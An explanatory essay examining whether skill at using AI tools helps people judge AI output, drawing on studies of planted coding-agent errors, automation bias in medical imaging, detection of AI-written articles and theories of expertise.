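# Reviewers' skill with AI tools and their ability to judge AI output

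## What reviewing AI output involves

AI systems now write software, draft documents, read medical scans and recommend decisions. In many of these uses, a person is supposed to check the output before anyone relies on it. This reviewer decides whether to accept, correct or reject the output, and may be the same person who asked for it. Organisations that appoint reviewers have to decide what the job requires. One possible requirement is tool skill, the ability to get good work out of an AI system by choosing suitable tasks, giving instructions and refining the results. Someone who uses a tool badly might plausibly judge its output badly too, but that depends on what reviewing involves.

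Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own to reach a goal. One task, CONFLICTS, called for a function that merges overlapping class bookings in the same room but keeps back-to-back classes separate, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. In one version, the researchers planted an error to see whether reviewers would find it. The function compared the two times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged back-to-back classes. It still passed the checks that participants had to run before submitting, which the researchers had warned them covered only basic functionality. Of the twelve people who had to decide whether this function was good enough, one fixed it. The group's average confidence that the solution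 met every requirement was 4.08 out of 5.

On another task, BILLING, the agent's function failed to subtract refunds from a member's total, and 9 of 12 people caught the mistake. The agent and the interface were the same in both tasks, so an average over several planted errors (39% in this study) depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

### The steps of a review

Studies of reviewers at work describe a fairly regular sequence of steps. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) observed ten developers through 34 code reviews. The developers first worked out what the change was for, then repeatedly went through the steps of understanding a piece of code, assessing it, and deciding whether to accept, reject, comment or look for more information. *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, 2025) observed ten experienced reviewers,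 who also typically built up context before inspecting anything. For AI systems generally, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Together, these accounts give the CONFLICTS reviewer five tasks: know what the brief required, notice that something may be wrong, find evidence, decide, and then correct or reject.

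Besides tool skill, two kinds of competence can help with these steps: subject knowledge, which covers the field the output is about (here, Python), and failure knowledge, which covers where and how a given AI system tends to go wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the same distinction, between domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measuring what overseers know about the domain, the AI model and the oversight task. Their examples do not include skill at getting good output from the system.

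*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight competencies from 40 articles on the use of AI in research. One is prompt engineering, or writing effective instructions, with a count of 38. Another is domain expertise and oversight of outputs, with a count of 123. These counts are only a rough guide because they come from two overlapping analyses. They also reflect what writers believe matters, which is weaker evidence than a test of who catches errors.

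It is often hard for a reviewer to know what the brief required. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a project in which a coding agent received a series of requests, and its code for the ninth broke something from an earlier one. The ninth request didn't mention what broke, the agent's conversation contained nothing from the eighth, and a grader who ran only the newest test would have accepted the code. Subject knowledge helps a reviewer see what a requirement implies. Knowing how agents fail also helps, because a reviewer who knows that an agent can work without a record of earlier requests has a reason to reread them.

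Next, the reviewer has to notice the error. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection problem, in which a cue has to be available and the overseer has to spot it and interpret it correctly. In CONFLICTS the cue was one character in a line of code. A reviewer might look there because they know that coding agents sometimes mishandle boundaries, or because they know that human programmers always have. The first reason draws on failure knowledge and the second on subject knowledge, and an observer could not tell which one led the reviewer to look.

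Simply being suspicious also helps reviewers catch errors. In the Dissanayake study, participants fixed 12 of 24 planted errors that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though that group had only six people.

A reviewer who suspects a problem then needs evidence, and most of the unsuccessful reviews stopped at this step. Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 reviews of code with a silent planted error. In six, the participant ran only the mandatory check. In 23, the participant added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five, the participant tested a real risk unrelated to the error. The evidence has to be specific. In BILLING, a test with a cancelled charge is relevant to the task but would miss the error, while a charge followed by an equal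 refund exposes it because the balance should be zero.

Inventing that test takes subject knowledge, or at least a close reading of the brief. Tool skill can speed this up, since the agent will write tests on request, but the reviewer still has to see what those tests leave out. Reviewers can also find some evidence only if they know where to look in the tool. In at least 43 of 300 failures that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined, a test that failed in grading had already failed in the agent's own test results, and nothing later in the log showed it passing. A reviewer who reads the log might notice this, but it can't be seen from the finished code alone.

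Deciding is a separate step because people can have the evidence and misread it. In 35 of the 71 reviews, the participant produced something that exposed the error, but in five of those the participant did not see what it meant. Effective oversight also requires more than competence. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs the authority to act and the willingness to use it, and Langer and colleagues include self-control and fitting intentions among their conditions. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort, which more knowledge of Python or of agents would not obviously have changed.

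The last step is to correct or reject the output. In four reviews, the participant recognised the error but failed to repair it. Tool skill plausibly matters a good deal here, since repair often means getting the agent to do the job properly on a second attempt, though a good programmer can also edit the code directly. Dissanayake and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the participant fixed it. A study scored this way could find that skilled users catch more errors when they are only better at repairing them.

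### Reviewing one's own requests, other people's, and for a score

The skills a reviewer needs also depend on the reviewer's position. Someone who checks output that they prompted knows what they meant, which makes the first step easier, but they also carry any misunderstanding of the task from the prompt into the check. Someone who works with an agent must also judge its requests to run commands or open files, and the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and distinguished reviewing code from approving actions. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative, but they suggest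 that care in one kind of checking doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

Someone who checks output that another person prompted first has to reconstruct the intention. In software, this review usually takes place in a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague must approve before it enters the shared code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% when the pull request was AI-written and 14.6% when it was human-written. The practitioners also put weight on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, so tool skill is also something the reviewer looks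 for in someone else.

People's actions may differ from what they report. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted. A good deal of AI-written code may also get no independent check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that human involvement in others often consists of steering the agent.

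A grader scores outputs so that others can compare AI systems or a developer can train a model on the scores, and usually doesn't need to repair anything. The requirements are fixed in advance, and the grader's main job is to apply them consistently. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers examined complete agent messages, file changes, repeated runs and execution errors, and compared the failures with the fixed requirements. They were checking the test tasks as much as the agents, and 61 of the 123 candidate tasks were kept. A mistake in ordinary review lets through one bad output, but a grader's mistake can distort a published comparison or a model's training.

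### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and automation bias

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer tells good output from bad. Suppose a reviewer receives 20 functions, 4 of which are wrong, and flags 5 as wrong: 3 that really are and 2 that are fine. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags or changes, here 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. Both numbers are necessary, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate and is useless. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. This reviewer judged 17 of 20 functions correctly, or 85%, while a colleague who accepted all 20 without reading them would score 80% and catch nothing. (Signal detection theory has formulas that combine the two rates into one measure of detection ability.)

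Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 49.0% of the incorrect assertions. They accepted 73.9% of the correct ones, so they wrongly flagged about 26%. Someone guessing at random would flag correct and incorrect assertions at the same rate, so the programmers had some ability to tell them apart, but not much. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 97 seconds on the incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on the ones they recognised as incorrect.

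Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. A missed error doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. The clearest evidence is a person who was right without the system and then wrong with it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a case in which incorrect computer prompts led readers of scans to miss cancers they had identified unaided. Under a narrow definition like this, the bias can look modest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, put its frequency at about 7% "in its purest form".

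Other study designs give much larger figures. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. According to *Source-Dependent Deference*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures can include cases that a radiologist would have misread anyway, so they don't contradict the 7%.

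The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Three claims about tool skill

People who say that reviewers should be good with AI tools may mean that nobody can judge AI output well without tool skill, that anyone with tool skill can judge it well, or only that skilled users tend to be better reviewers on average.

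Skill with an AI tool can predict good reviewing without being necessary or sufficient for it. In an invented group of 20 reviewers, 10 are skilled with the tool. Seven of the skilled reviewers catch most errors, and so do four of the unskilled. Skill predicts good reviewing in this group, but three skilled people review badly and four unskilled people review well. A correlation between skill and catch rate is therefore no argument for making skill a condition of the job.

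If some reviewers get poor results from the tool themselves but still catch errors at an acceptable rate without raising many false alarms, that would count against the claim that reviewing requires skill with the tool. One example would be a veteran programmer who has never worked with an agent but spots the boundary mistake in CONFLICTS. Defenders of the claim could narrow it to cases where the evidence is in the agent's logs or session history. The narrower claim seems more defensible anyway, but it would need a separate test.

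If skilled users of AI tools missed many errors in a field they don't know, that would be strong evidence that skill with the tools isn't enough to judge AI output. The field has to be unfamiliar because, if expert prompters who are also expert programmers review code well, either kind of expertise could be the reason.

The claim that skill with AI tools predicts the ability to judge AI output fails if skilled and unskilled users have similar catch rates and similar false-alarm rates in a sample large enough to reveal a difference. The association might also disappear when researchers compare people with equal subject knowledge. Employers could then still use tool skill to select reviewers, as long as it went together with subject knowledge, but they could not count on training in prompting to improve reviewers' judgment.

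The evidence so far mostly concerns tool experience, meaning how long, how often and for what a person has used AI systems, rather than skill. Studies by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Kaufman and Murali found no link between tool experience and success at finding errors. But years of use may or may not have made participants skilled, and with 36 and 86 participants, the two studies could also have missed a modest link.

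## The argument that a reviewer must be able to use the tool

Few studies have measured tool skill itself, so the case for requiring it of reviewers rests mainly on an argument. In its strongest form the argument has three premises:

1. The skills that let someone produce good work are the same skills that let them recognise it.
2. Evaluating AI output is a more advanced ability than using AI, and people have to learn the simpler one first.
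3. Regular use of an AI system teaches people how it fails, and someone who doesn't use it has no good way to find out.

If these premises are all true, a person who can't get good work out of an AI tool will probably judge its output badly too. The premises don't depend on each other, so the argument could still hold if one were false. If people have to learn to use AI before they can evaluate it, then use is necessary for reviewing, but if use only teaches them about failures, it might just be helpful.

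### Producing good work and recognising it

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) made the best-known case that the skills people need to do something well are often the same ones they need to tell whether anyone has done it well. One of their examples was grammar. Someone who doesn't know a rule will break it and won't notice when another writer does.

The paper is best known for its results on self-assessment. In one study, 45 students took a logic test with 20 questions. The bottom quarter got 9.6 right on average but thought they had got 14.2. People dispute how much this shows. A writer in Scientific American points out that the best students also guessed about 14, when they had got about 17, so neither group was terrible at guessing. But a reviewer has to judge a piece of work rather than guess their own score, and Kruger and Dunning tested the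 ability to judge work in a separate experiment.

Seventeen students who had scored in the bottom quarter on a grammar test and 19 who had scored in the top quarter later each graded five tests that other students had completed. The correlation between their grades and the real scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The strong students' grades were off by about 1.8 questions on each 20-question test, and the weak students' by about 3.5.

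People who were worse at grammar were also worse at judging other people's grammar, but they still had some ability to judge it. Kruger and Dunning had predicted that weak performers would be less able to recognise good work, and finding that they are less able can't show that reviewers *must* be able to do the task.

Another problem is that the test didn't ask anyone to write. Each question showed a sentence with part of it underlined, and students decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. To grade a classmate's answer, a student had to answer the same question again. It would be surprising if people who got the questions wrong the first time had then graded them well. Participants in the study of humour also rated jokes without writing any, so these experiments mostly connect one kind of judging with another.

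The last experiment in the paper is more relevant to the argument, because participants had to solve problems. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students a logic test, then gave a random half of them a short training packet on that type of problem. All the students then marked which of their own answers they thought were right. The training helped students recognise the limits of their ability, which suggests that knowing how to do a task improves judgment of it. But the students were taught logic, not how to use a tool, and the training took only about ten minutes.

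In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to understand and discuss that work as its practitioners do. They say contributory experts normally have both, so they would agree with Kruger and Dunning that people who can do the work can judge it. But they disagree that only those people can. In their view, talking about a job doesn't teach anyone to do it, but someone who spends long enough among practitioners can learn to make technical judgments as well as they do.

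Harry Collins coined the term "interactional expertise" while studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, though the idea goes back to earlier debates about artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large detectors would require. It hadn't. Barish agreed that the new configuration could add its own noise, but he regarded this as a matter of hard work, not a fundamental problem.

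Collins isn't a physicist, but he had found a gap in a physicist's reasoning, which looks a lot like good reviewing. But he was drawing on the arguments of a disaffected scientist who had worked on the project. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he disagreed with the physicists, and Collins and Evans now call that attempt futile.

Researchers have also tested interactional expertise with the imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to two people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges couldn't tell colour-blind people from people with normal vision by talking to them about colour. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes another game in which blind people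 passed as sighted more successfully than sighted people passed as blind. One explanation is that blind people spend their whole lives among people who talk about seeing, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field, though the organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove signs of personal style.

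Arsal and colleagues modified the imitation game to make it more like reviewing. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Judges then read one description at a time and decided whether it was genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted people with little contact with blind people, and sighted specialists in the education and rehabilitation of blind people. The researchers report evidence that people can acquire the relevant knowledge by immersion in a group.

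These experiments give the reply some support, but they mainly measure whether people can talk like members of a group or spot someone who is pretending. A reviewer has to find wrong statements in a piece of work, and a person could sound exactly like a physicist but miss an error in a physicist's calculation. A review in American Scientist also objected that seeing colours is a normal human capacity and not an expertise, which makes it an odd stand-in for professional work. Everyday practice does support Collins and Evans, who argue that peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise, since reviewers of papers and grant applications have to assess work they don't do themselves.

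Reviewing is still hard for outsiders. Collins needed years among the physicists, and a manager who has sat near programmers for a month would not qualify. Collins and Evans also suggest that an understanding gained only through talk will fade or become distorted without continued contact with people who do the work, though they say this idea still needs testing.

Sometimes, though, a reviewer needs neither kind of expertise, because checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose someone asks an AI system for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Finding them by hand takes a long search, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication, which most people can do on paper without knowing how to find factors.

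This works because the request contains the whole requirement and the reviewer can test it directly. The BILLING task in the Dissanayake study is fairly similar, since a reviewer could run the refund test without being able to write the function, though they would have to think of the test first. Grading a grammar test is at the other extreme, since the grader can only answer the questions again. Kruger and Dunning's argument becomes stronger the more a review resembles grading grammar.

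Even if Kruger and Dunning were entirely right, and only people who can do a task could judge it, reviewers still wouldn't need tool skill. Kruger and Dunning were writing about the ability to do the task, not the ability to operate a tool that does it. An experienced programmer who has never opened a coding agent can write the function in CONFLICTS, so they would qualify as a reviewer by this standard, while someone who gets good functions from an agent but couldn't write or follow one would not.

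The distinction mattered less before AI systems could do so much of the work. In the preprint *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues that the quality of a person's work used to follow their competence closely. In Koch's view, a novice using AI can now produce something that looks like an expert's work, because part of the competence is in the system. If Koch is right, good results with an AI tool are poor evidence that someone has the skills Kruger and Dunning had in mind.

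Defenders of the argument can answer that people rarely get good work from an AI system on the first attempt. Users reject a draft, explain what is wrong with it and ask for another, so they are constantly reviewing its output. This seems to me the best reason to expect skilled users to be good reviewers.

But on this account, judgment is part of what makes people skilled with the tool, and they could have that judgment without learning the tool. The link between skill and judgment should also weaken as AI systems improve, because a user who gets an acceptable first draft doesn't have to reject anything.

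### Whether use comes before evaluation

Education researchers have drawn up several frameworks for AI literacy, including an influential one that Ng and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) summarises it as having four parts: know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethical issues. If the first three are stages learned in order, people learn to use AI before they learn to evaluate it, and a reviewer who can't use the tool has skipped a stage.

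Ng and colleagues appear to have assumed this order. They based their framework on a review of earlier publications, and the framework's steps closely follow Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals in which understanding and applying come before evaluating and creating. Teachers find such a classification useful for planning lessons, but that doesn't show that people must learn to use something before they can evaluate it. For example, a passenger who has never driven can tell that the driver went through a red light.

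To test whether skill in using AI comes before skill in evaluating its output, researchers would have to measure the two separately in the same people. If use does come first, many people should be good at using AI and bad at evaluating its output, but hardly anyone should be the reverse. A correlation between the two skills wouldn't be enough to show this, because both might grow with general education.

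Existing measures can make such a test difficult. Das and colleagues surveyed 212 first-year engineering students with a knowledge test that combined "use and evaluate" in one category of four questions. Answers within the category were so inconsistent that the researchers didn't interpret it separately. When the students rated their own abilities on a scale from 0 to 1, those with more AI experience rated themselves higher than the others on use (0.70 against 0.53) and on evaluation (0.67 against 0.54). This would fit the ladder, but students' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI had practically no correlation with their scores on the knowledge test (0.01).

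Under Long and Magerko's 2020 framework, as cited by Das and colleagues, people with AI literacy can judge AI technologies critically, work and communicate with AI, and use it as a tool. Evaluation comes first in the list, and nothing in the definition makes it depend on use. This framework is also a proposal, so it can't refute Ng and colleagues' choice to place use below evaluation. But if researchers can reasonably define AI literacy either way, an employer can't justify a job requirement by pointing to one of the definitions.

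The word "use" is also too broad. Trying a chatbot a few times might be enough to reach the lower step, but getting good work out of it takes far more skill. "Evaluate" is just as broad, since a person might know that a system is unsuitable for legal research and still miss the one false citation in a memo.

### What regular use teaches

People who work with an AI system every day see a great deal of its output, so they probably learn something about the patterns in its writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found evidence that some of them learn a lot. They hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers produced the other half by giving a language model the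 title and subtitle of each published article and having it write one of similar length. The readers worked in batches of 60, rated their confidence and explained every decision. Nobody told them which articles they had got wrong.

The researchers started with five readers. Four of them either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. In the first batch, these four recognised 56.7% of the AI-written articles but also labelled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI, which is close to guessing. The fifth reader edited AI-written text every day and got nearly everything right.

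Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth reader and found four. As a group, the five frequent users recognised 92.7% of the AI-written articles in the first batch and mislabelled 3% to 4% of the human-written ones. Only these five went on to the other four batches, which included articles that a model had paraphrased or had "humanised" by following instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

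| How the AI articles were produced | AI articles recognised by majority vote | AI articles recognised by individual readers | Highest share of human articles mislabelled by one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7–96.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 86.7–100% | 10% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 16.7–100% | 10% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 100% | 0–100% | 23.3% |

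The five readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, an AI-written one that they took for human work. Individual readers were less reliable, but they tended to notice different things, so the others could usually outvote one person's mistake.

The five were not typical frequent users. Russell and colleagues had recruited ten new people who often used language models and had a professional background in editing or writing. Six of them didn't qualify, five because they failed a short test of difficult articles and one because they didn't reach 90% accuracy on the full first batch. This selection makes sense for finding the upper limit of human performance, which was the researchers' aim, but the results can't show how well an ordinary frequent user would do. The comparison on the first batch is also biased in the five's favor, since they had to do well on it to be included.

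A background in language doesn't seem to explain their success by itself, because three of the four readers who did badly also had jobs that involved writing or editing. The fourth worked in finance and used AI every day, but not for writing. Perhaps people learn most from using AI on the kind of work they later judge, though four people are too few to give more than a hint of this.

The frequent users' explanations suggest what they had learned. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, including words that language models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9%, for example when a writer kept listing exactly three items, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, quotations in 22.3% and clarity in 19.5%. One reader noticed the names of the people in the articles. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o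 articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

The less experienced readers also had theories, but these were often bad. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI systems, although people make more small mistakes. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. This supports the idea that regular use can teach people things about AI output that others don't realise they are missing.

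Lessons from one model may not apply to the next. One of the five readers recognised at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none of the humanised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Another, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, mislabelled 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude batch. But three others who had never used Claude recognised at least 96.7% of its articles. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may have different habits, so we can't assume the same accuracy with the systems people use in 2026.

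People also may not have to use an AI system to learn how it tends to behave. Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, and compiled the lists into a guidebook with examples. They used the guidebook to instruct language models, but a person who had never used a language model could read it too. The study didn't test whether reading it would help. Collins and Evans's work suggests that a reviewer could also learn about a tool's failures by spending a lot of time with people who use it.

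Some people also use AI a lot without learning much about it. In the survey by Das and colleagues, students with more AI experience rated their own AI literacy higher than students with less experience did, but they answered 55% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 60% for the less experienced group. The difference was small and the test wasn't very reliable. Most of the more experienced students also described their use as only moderate or regular, so they had far less practice than a professional who edits AI text every day.

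### Recognising AI text and judging whether it is right

The readers in the experiment had to say whether a person or an AI had written an article, which they could do without knowing whether the article was true. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important cue for their readers. Stylistic cues such as the word "vibrant" or lively prose don't show whether an article's facts are right.

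A reviewer usually already knows that the output came from an AI system, so recognising its style doesn't help them find mistakes. Suppose a reviewer receives 20 AI-written reports, all in the typical style, and 4 contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who treated the style as a warning sign would flag all 20, catching the 4 with mistakes but also wrongly flagging the other 16. A useful cue has to be more common in the wrong reports than in the right ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of most cues that reveal AI authorship.

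Quotations are a partial exception. In the experiment, the researchers asked the language models to include quotations from relevant experts but gave them little more than a headline. A reader who noticed that all the experts sounded alike had found a sign of AI authorship and a good reason to suspect that the quotations were made up. The readers in the experiment could stop after answering "AI", but a reviewer would then have to look for the source of each quotation.

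Everyday use should also teach people about style more easily than about errors. People who prompt an AI system always know where the text came from, so each response gives them another example of AI writing. But they learn about a mistake only if they notice it, someone tells them or something goes wrong later. Eleven of the twelve people who reviewed the faulty function in CONFLICTS didn't fix it. In ordinary work, many of them might have used the agent for months and gone on believing that it handled back-to-back bookings correctly. Testing whether frequent users still catch more of these silent errors than other people requires experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

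## Tool experience and subject knowledge as predictors of caught errors

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who planted the errors in CONFLICTS and BILLING, comes closest to a direct test. They also asked their 36 participants how well they knew Python and how much they used AI agents, to check whether either predicted who would fix the errors.

Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the required checks, and one that passed them but contained a silent error. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions.

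### Python proficiency and experience with agents

The six participants who called themselves beginners in Python, meaning they could read and write simple scripts, fixed 16.7% of the silent errors. The 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and the 7 advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. The correlation between proficiency and fixing errors was 0.34 (p = .041). Experience with agentic tools, meaning how often people handed multi-step tasks to an AI system, had no detectable association with fixing errors (p > .48).

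The figures for Python depend on very few errors. Each participant reviewed only two functions with silent errors, so the beginners together fixed about two errors and the advanced programmers about eight. With 36 people, a sample correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true correlation from almost zero to about 0.6. Even if the sample correlation for tool experience had been exactly zero, the true one could still be about 0.3. So the study provides some evidence that knowing Python helps and none that experience with agents does, but it can't show that Python matters more.

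An error counted as caught only if the participant repaired it, which could favour good programmers. Participants recognised four errors that they failed to repair. If all four were the beginners', the beginners recognised about half of their 12 errors, close to the share that the advanced programmers fixed.

Participants rated their own Python skill, and people who call themselves advanced may differ from beginners in other ways, such as how much they care about getting the code exactly right. The researchers asked only about experience with agents, so the result is evidence against choosing reviewers by how much they use AI, but it is weak evidence about people who are unusually good at using it.

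### What happened when people missed an error

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error. Spending longer on a task also didn't guarantee a fix. Participants spent more time on CONFLICTS (8.7 minutes on average) than on BILLING (6.1 minutes), but far more of them fixed the error in BILLING.

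People who missed an error rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 reviews that left the error in place, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a bit more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't spend more time or run more checks than other participants, so an employer couldn't find careful reviewers by asking applicants how careful they are.

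In interviews, one participant said they ran the test cases and the required check, and when both passed, they "assumed the solution was correct". Another had mostly copied the instructions into the prompt and asked the agent to handle edge cases. This is sensible, and a skilled user might well do the same, but it leaves the agent to decide which cases matter. A third participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored letter case. When they tried it, the function failed.

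Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The share of reviews that went beyond the required check didn't rise, and was above 91% in both rounds. But in the second round, the extra checks addressed a real risk in the brief in 63% of reviews, up from 50%, and participants recognised the error 54% of the time, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

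Part of this improvement could come from practice with the tasks, and suspecting a trap is a better strategy in an experiment than at work. Still, the improvement after one round of results was larger than the gap between intermediate and advanced programmers. Perhaps experience with agents didn't help because it had rarely included this kind of feedback.

### Programmers whose experience made no difference

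Kaufman and Murali's experiment with programmers weakens the evidence for subject knowledge. They found no link with tool experience, but they also found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted how accurately people judged AI-written assertions. Their 86 participants each judged ten assertions, so their result deserves at least as much weight as the correlation among 36 people.

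The study could have missed a real effect for two reasons. Most participants reported at least moderate proficiency in Python, so there may have been too few beginners to reveal a difference. The accuracy measure also combined correct and incorrect assertions. If experienced programmers were more suspicious in general, they would catch more of the incorrect assertions but reject more of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy could stay the same.

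How people check may matter more than their background. Kaufman and Murali asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. Of the 50 judgments, 11 were wrong, and 7 of those involved intuition, where the programmer felt that the assertion looked right or wrong without working through it systematically. When programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually found an input that would break it, often to confirm a suspicion they already had.

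Experienced programmers don't necessarily choose better ways to check AI-generated code. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from scientists who program, most of them at American universities. Each scientist described one occasion when they used an AI tool and how they decided whether its code was acceptable. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The checks they mentioned varied little with programming experience.

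Confidence did vary with experience, as less experienced programmers trusted the AI tool more than themselves and experienced programmers did the opposite. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure whether the code was right, so experienced programmers might still catch more errors with the same check. For example, two people can run the same function and look at the same graph, but only one may know that the curve shouldn't slope downwards.

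### Directing an AI system and checking its work

Experience with a tool is a poor measure of skill with it, so it would help to observe what people do with the tool. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations that people had with the company's AI system, Claude, during one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. The researchers used Claude to classify the conversations. Of the 24 behaviours that they associate with using AI well, such as clarifying a goal or checking facts, they looked for the 11 that are visible in a conversation.

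Users refined Claude's work over several exchanges, instead of accepting the first response, in 85.7% of the conversations. In these, they were 5.6 times more likely to question Claude's reasoning and 4 times more likely to point out missing context than in the other conversations. This fits the idea that people get good work from AI by repeatedly judging its drafts.

However, the link between refining and questioning may partly result from how they were measured. A user who asks Claude to justify its answer is continuing the exchange past the first response, so one action could count as both. Longer conversations also give users more chances to show any of the measured behaviors. Anthropic describes the findings as correlations and notes that a third factor, such as task complexity, could explain them.

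Direction and checking are easier to separate in the 1,209 conversations (about 12% of the total) in which Claude produced a finished output, such as a document or code. The table shows how much more or less common each behaviour was in these conversations than in the others.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced a finished output |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
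| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users can evidently give an AI a lot of direction without checking its work much. In these conversations, they gave more direction, which is a large part of tool skill, but did less visible checking. They also refined the work more, so the conversations should have contained more checking if refining led people to check.

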